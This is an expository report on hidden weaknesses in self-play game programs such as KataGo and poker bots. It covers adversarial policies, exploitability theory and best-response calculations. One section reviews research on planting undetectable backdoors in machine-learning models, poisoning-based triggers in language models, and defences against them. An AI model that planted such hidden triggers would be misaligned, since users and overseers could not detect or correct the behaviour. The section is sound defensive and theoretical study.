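# Undiscovered exploitable strategies in learned game-playing systems

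## How learned Go and chess programs choose moves, and what makes one exploitable

Some of the strongest Go and chess programs started with only the rules and random moves, and became far stronger than any human by playing against themselves. An exploitable strategy here means a way of playing within the ordinary rules that gets a better result against one of these programs than perfect play would allow. At least one program that could beat any human had a weakness of this kind that no one had found. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program well beyond the best humans, even though amateur players could beat that opponent. Judging how general the problem is requires some rules of Go, an account of how these programs choose moves, and an exact definition of "weakness".

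### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first, and stones do not move after they are placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's chain by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole chain from the board. A chain with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it next turn. John Tromp and Bill Taylor's *The game of Go* defines the game in just ten rules, and Go programmers often use a version of them, according to the University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*.

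A chain is permanently safe if the opponent can never fill all its liberties, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces, or eyes. If the opponent plays a stone in a one-point eye, that stone has no liberties and captures nothing because the other eye is still open, so the opponent can fill neither. Go players call a group of stones with two eyes alive, and a group that cannot make two eyes or capture its way out is normally dead, even while it is still on the board. KataGo's rule document defines a stricter category, the pass-alive group, which the opponent could not capture even with unlimited consecutive moves.

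A player may pass, and two consecutive passes end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection that only their stones enclose. Human players first agree which stones are dead and remove them. Software in research matches omits this step and scores the board more or less as it stands. In the matches that Wang and colleagues ran, it removed enemy stones only from inside pass-alive groups. A player who leaves a dead enemy stone uncaptured can therefore fail to score a whole region.

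In Go, Black has the advantage of moving first, so White gets extra points called komi, often 7.5 but 6.5 in Wang and colleagues' matches. The half point rules out ties, whereas chess games can end in a draw. When Go players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and places several handicap stones before White's first move. Wang and colleagues judge that a human professional given nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

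### How the program picks a move

The common design comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its neural network takes a position $s$ and returns two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the network. The list $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each move, a first guess at what is worth playing. The number $v$ estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parts that produce $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ are called the policy network and the value network, though in AlphaZero and KataGo a single network produces both outputs.

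Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's policy network is competitive with top professionals even without any search. Most of the program's remaining strength comes from tree search. Starting from the current position, the program follows a path through a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position, runs the network on it, and updates the average value of every move along the path. Each repetition of this process is called a playout. Researchers state the amount of search in visits, the number of positions examined for each move.

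Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the rule that steers each walk. At every step the program gives each possible move $m$ a score and takes the move with the highest:

$$\text{score}(m) = v_m + 1.1\,p_m\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n_m}.$$

Here $v_m$ is the average value found so far beyond move $m$, $p_m$ is the policy network's probability for it, $n_m$ is the number of playouts that have tried it, and $T$ is the sum of $n_m$ over all the moves available at that point. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy network rates as probable but few playouts have tried. On the opponent's turns, the walk follows the replies that the program's own network rates as best for the opponent. After the last playout, the program plays the move with the highest $n_m$ in the current position, or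 draws one at random with the odds weighted by $n_m$.

As a made-up example of how the rule treats an unpopular move, suppose that 100 playouts have gone through the current position. Move A has a value of 0.60, a policy probability of 50% and 60 playouts, so it scores 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69. Move B has a value of 0.55, a policy probability of 1% and a single playout, so it scores 0.55 + 0.055, or about 0.61. The next playout therefore goes to A. If B is actually the winning move and the policy network gave it too low a probability, the search will explore it only slowly.

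This selectivity also makes these programs strong. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it played, and lost none of their 100 games. A modest amount of search is enough to surpass the best humans. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for KataGo at 64 visits a move. In that paper and this report, "superhuman" means stronger than the best people in ordinary play, but not necessarily in the worst case.

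### The self-play loop

The network learns from games in which the program plays both sides, choosing every move by search. At the end of each game the program has the result $z$ and, for every position, the vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ of probabilities that the search assigned to the moves. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

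The first term is the error in predicting who won. The second shrinks as the policy network's output gets closer to the search's result, so the network learns to imitate its own search. The last term discourages extreme values in $\theta$. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead. Imitating it therefore improves the network, which gives the next search a better starting point, and the cycle repeats.

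Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, running 700,000 training steps each time. The same method works across games, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. KataGo uses the same method with many changes that reduce the computation required. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games, which cover only a tiny fraction of Go's roughly $10^{172}$ possible states.

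The training loss averages errors over positions from the program's games against itself. It does not measure the worst case, and positions that neither side steers towards barely count. Designers add randomness to compensate. At the root of each search, KataGo mixes the policy network's probabilities (weighted 75%) with random noise (25%) so that it considers unlikely moves. Wu found in informal tests that this was not always enough, because the search could drop a good move after a bad first evaluation and leave it undiscovered. He therefore forced a minimum number of playouts through every move that had received any. This helps with single moves, but a plan that succeeds only after fifty moves, each of which looks poor, is harder to find by chance.

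Self-play may protect a program from some exploits and leave it open to others. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have removed easy exploits, because a copy of the program would have found them during training and the program would have learned to counter them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, so that the program develops habits that no opponent punishes during training.

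### Value, best response and exploitability

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games: whatever one player gains, the other loses. A policy is a rule that gives a player's move, or the probabilities of its moves, in every position. The policy network is one such rule, but an opponent faces the policy of the whole program, search included. Write $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ for the first player's average payoff when the two players use policies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out, every finite game of this kind has a single value,

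$$v_1^* = \max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2),$$

which is what the first player gets when both sides play perfectly. A perfect policy secures at least this much on average against any opponent whatever.

Now fix one player's policy $\sigma$ and let the opponent choose freely. The policy that scores highest against $\sigma$ is the best response to it. Exploitability is the amount by which the best response beats the opponent's fair share. In the form that *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses,

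$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma'} u_{\text{opp}}(\sigma,\sigma') - v^*_{\text{opp}},$$

the opponent's highest attainable payoff against the policy, minus the opponent's payoff under perfect play. It is never negative, and it is zero for a perfect policy.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how to calculate exploitability. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, perfect play is to choose each throw a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. If a player instead chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, averaging 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. No mixture of the three can average more than 0.25, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25 points a game.

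In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays paper loses every time to anyone who answers with scissors, so their exploitability is 1, the worst possible. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on poker, makes the general point that a best response gets the most out of one fixed opponent but may itself be easy for others to exploit. Similarly, an adversary, a player trained to beat one particular program (its victim), need not be good at Go.

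With a half-point komi, perfect play in Go wins for one colour, but nobody knows which on the full board. If it is White, beating a program that plays Black doesn't show a weakness in the program, because Black loses to perfect play anyway. Timbers and colleagues average results over both colours, which cancels out this advantage. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, two perfect players who swap colours average 0.5 each. An opponent that wins 97% of its games, playing half of them with each colour, therefore shows that the program's exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. The exact figure could be higher, because a better opponent might exist. Finding it requires the true best response, which no computer can calculate in a game as large as Go.

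Exploitability is an exact measure, but it is rather blunt in chess and Go because it doesn't account for how hard the winning policy is to find. Timbers and colleagues illustrate this with two chess programs, one that plays superbly but loses to a single very clever line and another that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

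### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating such as Elo, the scale used in chess, is in effect a weighted average of a player's results against the opponents it has actually met. Exploitability depends on a single opponent, the one among all possible opponents that would do best against the player, and the rating gives that opponent no weight if the player has never met it. The rock-heavy player above would look excellent in a club whose members all favoured scissors. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that testing software against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle programs that exploit those opponents' flaws but are exploitable themselves.

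The gap between the two measurements would matter little if skill were transitive, because anyone who beat the champion would also beat everyone the champion beats, and would soon reach the top of the ratings. Skill is non-transitive where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as with rock, scissors and paper. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains such cycles with at least $2^{1000}$ members. The proof relies on the length of the game. Each player can make at least a thousand yes-or-no choices before either result is out of reach, so a policy can encode a number in its early moves, and the two sides can then play out whatever result a prearranged table assigns to that pair of numbers. No sensible player would play this way, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the policies in these giant cycles are weak.

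One hypothesis about strong players represents a game as a spinning top, with skill as the height and the amount of cycling, where styles counter one another in a loop, as the width. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards perfect play, where skill should decide nearly everything. Human games fit this shape reasonably well. An analysis in *JiangJun* (2023) of more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) found the most cycling among players of middling strength.

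The KataGo result is hard to reconcile with the narrow tip of the spinning top, which implies that cycles are rare among the strongest players. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. This cycle includes players from near the bottom of the skill range to very near the top. A survey of human games, or of games between programs all built to play well, would probably have missed it, because those populations contain no player like the adversary.

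### Three claims that are easy to run together

An "undiscovered weakness" in a program may be only a losing line, a sequence of legal moves that beats the program from a position where it could have avoided losing with perfect play. Wang and colleagues assume that such lines exist in Go, where perfect play is infeasible to compute, and a formal argument supports them. But the line might require two hundred moves that only a far stronger player could find, and a single random choice by the program could lead the game away from it.

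The claim that a strategy wins reliably with little computation is much bigger. Such a strategy has to keep working when the program varies its moves, and it must take far less computation than building a better player. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded computation as well as win rates, since one could also beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer. They also looked for non-transitivity, where an ordinary player beats the adversary but loses to the victim. This pattern indicates that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific flaw in the victim rather than through general strength.

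Whether someone can find the strategy depends on the searcher as well as the program. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, though they did not use its weights, and they had thousands of processor-days of computation available. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaws. Those years of play were evidence about what strong humans find in normal use, but they were poor evidence that no winning strategy could be found with relatively little computation, and no evidence that the program had no losing lines.

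## Why theory allows undiscovered weaknesses in a strong player

Perfect play exists for both chess and Go, but nobody knows what it is on full-sized boards. A program can fall well short of perfect play and still beat every opponent it meets, as long as none of them steers the game into positions where the program errs. A game with 21 counters can show how this happens. It is harder to say whether anything in a real program's training prevents it.

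### What a perfect player has to get right

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the founding result in 1913, with chess as his example. In any two-player game where both players can see everything, chance plays no part and play must end, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. The usual proof labels every finished position with its result, then works backwards. A position one move from the end gets the best result that the player to move can reach from it. Positions two moves from the end get their labels from those, and so on back to the starting position. Chess and Go qualify because their rules prevent endless games. Chess has draws for repetition and for long stretches without a capture or a pawn move, and the Go rules that programmers use forbid any move that recreates an earlier board position.

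These labels provide an exact test for weakness. If they show that White can force a win, a program playing White is unexploitable only if every move it might make, in every position an opponent could steer it into, leaves White still able to force a win. If they show a draw, the program must never move into a position where its opponent can force a win. If they show that the program's side loses against perfect play, no move can worsen its guaranteed result.

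A program can pass this test while playing badly in positions that its own moves always avoid. It can also pass while being completely predictable. A predictable player can be beaten at rock-paper-scissors, but a perfect chess player could publish all its replies in advance without giving its opponents any advantage. An exploit in chess or Go therefore always depends on a mistake by the program.

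Nobody can run this test on a Go program. Even at 400 moves each, KataGo's 4.2 million training games would contain fewer than 2 billion positions, or less than one in $10^{162}$ of Go's roughly $10^{172}$ states. The program's own moves rule out many states, but even if they cut the total to its square root, $10^{86}$ would remain. The training positions are also far from a random sample, because they depend on the moves the program tends to play.

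Wang and colleagues are very probably right that KataGo must have weak spots, but self-play's small coverage of possible positions doesn't prove it. A player can be correct in positions it has never seen if it has learned a rule that applies to them, and neural networks are useful because they generalise in this way. Limited coverage leaves room for mistakes, but whether a program makes them depends on how well it generalises to positions unlike those it trained on.

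### A player that never makes a mistake against itself

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces 4 counters loses, because any move leaves one, two or three for the opponent to clear. A player who faces 5, 6 or 7 can leave 4 and win, so a player who faces 8 loses, and the same pattern repeats at every multiple of four. Perfect play is to leave a multiple of four whenever possible. The first player can therefore force a win by taking one counter, leaving 20.

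Suppose that training has produced a player with three habits. It takes 1 from 21, it takes 1 from every multiple of four, and it takes 3 everywhere else (or all the counters, if fewer than 3 are left). When it plays itself, the pile always shrinks in the same way:

$$21 \to 20 \to 19 \to 16 \to 15 \to 12 \to 11 \to 8 \to 7 \to 4 \to 3 \to 0.$$

The first mover faces 21, 19, 15, 11, 7 and 3, and makes the correct move each time. The second mover faces only multiples of four, where every move loses. Neither player makes a mistake, and a value network trained on the results would rate every position in these games correctly. More games of the same kind would not reveal any errors for training to correct.

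An opponent who moves second can beat this player by taking 2 from 20 on its first turn, leaving 18. The correct reply is to take 2 and leave 16, but the player takes 3 and leaves 15. The opponent then takes 3 and leaves 12, and the player faces only multiples of four for the rest of the game. A winning move exists from 16 pile sizes. The player gets eight of them wrong (5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14, 17 and 18), and self-play never reaches any of these. If the two sides alternate going first, the best response wins every game, so the player's exploitability is 0.5, the highest possible.

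### What random moves in training change

This flaw wouldn't survive real training, which deliberately includes some randomness. Even an opponent that moved second and chose its moves at random would beat the player in 8 out of every 27 games (about 30%), whereas it would never beat a perfect first mover. If training reached every pile size many times, tried every move and recorded each result separately, the player would learn the small piles first and then the larger ones that depend on them. It would eventually play perfectly, for much the same reason that Zermelo's proof works.

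Go is too large for randomness to have this effect. If an exploit takes ten unusual moves and the program makes each with a probability of 5% during training, all ten would occur together in about one game in ten trillion. The sequence would occur more often if the value network rates the position as improved after three or four moves, because the search will then explore those moves further and training will reinforce them. If the network evaluates the intermediate positions incorrectly, nothing directs the search towards the end of the plan, and the full sequence remains that rare. Random moves should therefore remove flaws that an opponent can exploit quickly or through steps that each bring a visible gain.

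### Theorems in favour of self-play

All this appears to contradict proofs, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, that idealised versions of self-play converge to an equilibrium no opponent can exploit. The oldest version is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, both players work out the best response to the average of the other's past play, then add that response to their own record. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' averages approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Heinrich and colleagues adapted the method in 2015 to games that unfold over many moves.

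Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the limits of the theorem. If both players start with rock, the best response is paper. After they have played enough paper, the best response becomes scissors, then rock, and the cycle repeats. In any single round, each player chooses one throw with certainty, which is as exploitable as a policy can be. Only the average over the whole history approaches a third of each.

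AlphaZero-style training meets none of the theorem's conditions. It runs for a limited time, and the developers usually release a recent network instead of an average of every policy the program has used. Most importantly, fictitious play requires an exact best response in every round, which means finding the most damaging policy in the entire game against the current opponent. A procedure that could do this would discover any weakness. AlphaZero-style training only improves the program's moves in positions that come up when it plays itself, so it may miss weaknesses that an exact best response would exploit.

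*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) examines what can happen without these ideal conditions. Self-play trains each new version of a program to beat the last. This produces steady progress if a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, but in a non-transitive game it may lose to some of them. Their simplest example, the disc game, represents each player as a point on a disc. A player beats opponents less than half a turn away in one direction and loses to those less than half a turn away in the other. Each new version can beat the previous one by moving a little further round, so self-play can circle for ever without producing a better player.

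Few games are purely cyclic like this one. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the contest between any set of trained players splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and most games have some of each. They also note that cycles often arise where players move simultaneously or hide information, which isn't the case in chess or Go, and that self-play has worked well in both games. Zermelo's theorem seems to give another reason to doubt that cycles matter in these games. If the players swap sides, a perfect player at least ties with every opponent over the two games, so it can't be part of a cycle.

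Zermelo's theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network of a given size can represent only some of them. Balduzzi and colleagues define a game between networks, in which the result depends on the design of the network as well as on the rules. If no network of that design plays perfectly, there may be no best one, and the strongest networks may beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even in a game with perfect information.

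They also point out that a limited set of players can give a misleading picture of a game. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better, because the cycle appears only when somebody plays scissors. Any list of a program's past opponents is finite, and without further assumptions about the game, no finite set of players can rule out an unseen opponent that, like scissors, beats the apparent best player.

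### Whether cycles disappear among strong players

The spinning-top hypothesis would supply one such assumption. If cycles become rare as players approach perfection, as Czarnecki and colleagues argue, they should pose little threat to a very strong program. To study what this would mean for training, Czarnecki and colleagues consider a simplified version of the hypothesis in which every policy belongs to a layer and beats everything in the layers below it, and cycles occur only within a layer. They prove that training against a collection of earlier players converges if the collection is at least as large as the relevant layer. Training against a single opponent, as plain self-play does, is enough when there are no cycles.

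Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that games in practice don't divide into such neat layers, and that there is no simple way to learn a layer's size without going through the entire game tree, which would be enough to solve the game. The guarantee is therefore of little use for certifying a particular program. KataGo beats amateurs but loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat. This cycle fits the layered picture badly, since all the members of a cycle must share a layer.

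The measurements show the predicted shape, but they come from limited samples. Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, with about 1,000 artificial players per game. Most were conventional search programs set to different depths, and some tried to lose. Their Go board was only 3 by 3, and even there the strongest players hadn't all converged on one style. In human chess games played on the website Lichess in 2020, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the most cycling at middling ratings and less towards either end. This matches the results for xiangqi.

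These samples, too, include no player trained only to beat one particular program. The narrow tip of the spinning top can still contain some cycles, and a program in even one cycle has an opponent that beats it. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm asked to beat a given set of players may find a very weak policy that happens to beat them. They mention such problems in the large projects that trained programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and suggest that cycles may cause more trouble for algorithms than for people.

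### What the difficulty of chess and Go proves

Complexity theory seems to offer a way to show that a strategy too large to check must contain mistakes. It studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so its results apply to versions of chess and Go generalised to $n$ by $n$ boards, for every $n$. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. Deciding the winner in either game is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. No algorithm can do it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. This result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

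A program whose running time grows only polynomially with board size must therefore misjudge some positions on large enough boards. The theorem doesn't show that this happens on a board of a fixed size, such as 8 by 8 or 19 by 19. A fixed board has a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could list the right move for each. That table would be enormous, but the theorem doesn't exclude a compact rule that gives the same answers on that board.

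The complexity results have other limits. The proofs concern arbitrary positions, including contrived ones that might never arise from the normal start, and a game can be very hard in general but have a simple safe plan from its opening position. The proofs also cover only a single algorithm that works for every board size. Developers could instead train a new network for each size, and although most complexity theorists expect that polynomial-size networks would fail too, nobody has proved it. Robson's proof uses the basic ko rule, which forbids only the immediate recreation of the previous position. The exact complexity is still unknown under the stricter repetition rule common in computer Go. The results make perfect play by a trained network implausible, but they don't identify any specific mistake or show that an opponent could cause one.

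### Weaknesses that someone has planted

If a program has a weakness, there might be no practical way to find it. Cryptographers have proved that this can happen when somebody plants the weakness deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. In their scenario, a dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and delivers a classifier that performs well in tests. With the key, the trainer can alter any input very slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong answer.

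One method uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The trainer adds a signature check to the classifier, which changes the output only when the input contains a valid signature. Someone who reads the code might spot the check, but finding an input that triggers it without the key would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The other method also hides the existence of the weakness. In certain simple networks, the trainer alters only the random numbers that go into the network at the start. No efficient test can then distinguish the altered network from an unaltered one, even with access to all the weights and training data, unless it can also solve mathematical problems that modern cryptography assumes are intractable.

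For example, a hypothetical Go program could play like KataGo but resign if the opponent's first 64 moves encode a valid digital signature. The opponent has between about 235 and 361 points to choose from on each of those moves, which is enough to encode a signature of 512 bits, a common length. Whoever held the signing key would win every game. Everyone else would face a superhuman player and could search for centuries without triggering the resignation, so the program could be maximally exploitable and still have a spotless record against them.

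None of this shows that accidental weaknesses are equally well hidden. The proof relies on someone generating a random key and building the weakness around it, which doesn't happen in ordinary self-play. Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone can potentially exploit a naturally occurring error in a classifier, while exploiting a planted one requires the key. Exploiting a planted error can also take a far smaller change to the input than natural errors usually need.

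Hiding one weakness doesn't remove the others. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more strongly than those the key provides. The proof that nobody can detect the planted flaw still holds, but it doesn't rule out other flaws that are easier to find.

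Another recent result suggests that training on examples is a poor way to create a perfectly hidden weakness. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a secret trigger rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

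Kaneko's defender starts with examples of inputs that set off the trigger, so the result doesn't imply that weaknesses in self-play programs are easy to find, even though these programs also learn from examples. For an undiscovered weakness in a Go program, nobody has a losing game to learn from, and the difficulty is finding the first one. The result is more relevant after someone has found a weakness, since it suggests that others could learn to reproduce the exploit from a reasonable number of examples.

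By contrast, the main result of Bogdanov and colleagues shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an accidental flaw can be provably infeasible to find. The result covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers can't shrink or stretch differences very much. Even when trained honestly, such a network contains pairs of different inputs that it maps to almost the same output, and no efficient algorithm can find any such pair. The theorem doesn't apply to KataGo, because KataGo's training adjusts its first layer along with the rest. Also, two positions that a network confuses need not lead to a bad move, let alone a losing strategy in Go.

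A defender might also try to recognise an exploit when it is used. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a defender who sees a complete model and one input, and must decide whether that input triggers a planted change. The paper proves that an efficient defence exists whenever the functions involved are efficiently learnable. For general circuits of polynomial size, a much broader class, it proves under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence can always work. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a planted flaw without locating it, depending on the mathematical properties of the correct answers. Nobody has shown that the correct moves in Go or chess have the properties this requires.

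### How common, cheap and findable

The weakness of the player with the 21 counters is easy to find, since even a random opponent sometimes beats it. Without the key, however, no feasible amount of computation would uncover the flaw in the Go program that resigns to a secret signature. The theory does not determine where a real self-play program falls between these extremes.

The theorems don't show how many separate weaknesses such a program is likely to have, or whether more training makes them rarer or only harder to reach. They also don't show how much computation is needed to find one, which matters most to anyone deciding how far to trust an unbeaten program. These questions have to be answered by measurement, and the clearest answers come from games small enough for a computer to calculate the best response exactly.

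## Tests in games where the worst case can be calculated

In 2011, researchers calculated for the first time exactly how much the best possible opponent could win from some of the leading competition poker programs. The programs played heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. On each turn a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise.

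Before the cards are dealt, one player must put in a bet called the big blind and the other must put in half as much. Results below are in milliblinds per hand, where a milliblind is a thousandth of a big blind. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 milliblinds in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750. Professionals commonly aim to win at least 50 milliblinds per hand.

### Calculating a best response in poker

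Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, start with a complete copy of a program's policy and work backwards from the end of the hand, much as in Zermelo's proof. But the best responder can't see the program's cards, so it must choose one action that does best on average against all the hands the program might hold. They calculate the probability of each hand from the policy. For example, if the program raises with every pair and rarely with anything else, a raise makes a pair more likely.

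Suppose there are 4 chips in the pot, the program bets 1 more in the last round, and the responder has a hand that beats only a bluff. Calling costs 1 chip and wins 5 if the program is bluffing. If a quarter of these bets are bluffs, calling gains 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.5 chips on average, so the best response is to call. If only a tenth are bluffs, calling loses an average of 0.4 chips, so the best response is to fold. A human opponent would have to estimate the bluffing rate from past hands, but the calculation uses the exact rate from the policy.

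The calculation must repeat the same comparison throughout a game with $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ states. Visiting them all would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson and colleagues avoided most of this work by following only the public events (the bets and shared cards) and evaluating all of a player's possible private hands together at each point. They also merged situations that differ only by a swap of suits. This left 24,570 separate pieces, which 72 processors could finish in just over a day.

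### Close matches and large weaknesses

Match results in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition gave almost no indication of how much four of the programs differed in exploitability. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, was exploitable for 300 milliblinds a hand. Two versions of Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta, lost to Rockhopper by 3 and 1 milliblinds a hand but were exploitable for only 135 and 141. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by 9 and was exploitable for 399.

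All of these programs would lose less to their worst opponent than a player who always folds would, but even the least exploitable could lose more than two and a half times what a professional hopes to win. Johanson and colleagues doubted that an opponent who didn't know the whole policy in advance could win that much.

Most of the programs had learned to play a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical, because the full game was too large to solve. Johanson and colleagues tracked the exploitability of two such policies as training continued. In the full game, it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. In the simplified game it kept falling, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed the rise in the full game.

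### Cepheus

The University of Alberta group then trained a program, Cepheus, on the full game. Cepheus also learned by self-play, but its method aims at an unexploitable policy (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). For every action at every decision point, the method keeps a running total of regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the policy's actual choices. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. Each pass covers the entire game, about 14 trillion decision points after merging equivalent suits, so the method also corrects choices in lines the current policy rarely plays.

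After 1,579 passes over 68.5 days on a cluster with 4,800 processor cores, the best response to Cepheus could win only 0.986 milliblinds a hand, below the threshold of 1 that Bowling and colleagues had set. Someone who played that best response without error for 12 hours a day for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved", meaning that Cepheus has a policy for play from the start whose remaining weakness is too small to detect in a lifetime.

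Bowling and colleagues also tested older programs against Cepheus, a nearly perfect opponent. They had Cepheus play a million pairs of hands against each program, swapping the cards within each pair to reduce the effect of luck.

| Program | Loss to its best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
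| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |

*Losses in milliblinds per hand.*

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, although it was exploitable for 235 milliblinds a hand. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better against Cepheus than the 2008 version did, but was 65% more exploitable. Its developers had used a training shortcut that improved ordinary play but guaranteed nothing about the worst case.

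A nearly perfect opponent can miss such a weakness because it isn't designed to exploit its opponents. *DeepStack* (2017) points out that a rock-paper-scissors player who almost always chooses rock still ties on average with a perfect opponent. A very exploitable poker program can therefore look sound even when tested against perfect play.

### Lower bounds in no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the competition version has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, too many to compute an exact best response. But any legal strategy that beats a program gives a lower bound on its exploitability. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built such a strategy, called local best response. It uses the program's policy to calculate the probability of each hand the program might hold, then picks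 the action with the highest expected payoff, assuming nobody bets again.

Local best response, a rather crude method, won at least 3,180 milliblinds a hand from each of four competition programs, more than four times what they would have lost by always folding. Two of the four, Slumbot and Act1, had placed second and third in the 2016 competition, where less than 24 milliblinds a hand separated the top three. Slumbot had beaten Act1, but it lost more to local best response than Act1 did.

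All four programs had trained on simplified games that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes their weakness to how they translate a bet size missing from the simplified game into one it includes. Lisý and Bowling's results suggest that the grouping of hands mattered more, since most of the losses remained when local best response used only a few standard bets.

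Unfamiliar bets did defeat a fifth program, which distinguished every hand but had trained with only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. When local best response used only these actions, it lost 536 milliblinds a hand, although an exact calculation showed that the program was exploitable for 90 milliblinds a hand. When the method could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. The first test would have wrongly suggested that the program was safe, because the method was too weak to find the small flaw and couldn't use the bets that exposed the large one.

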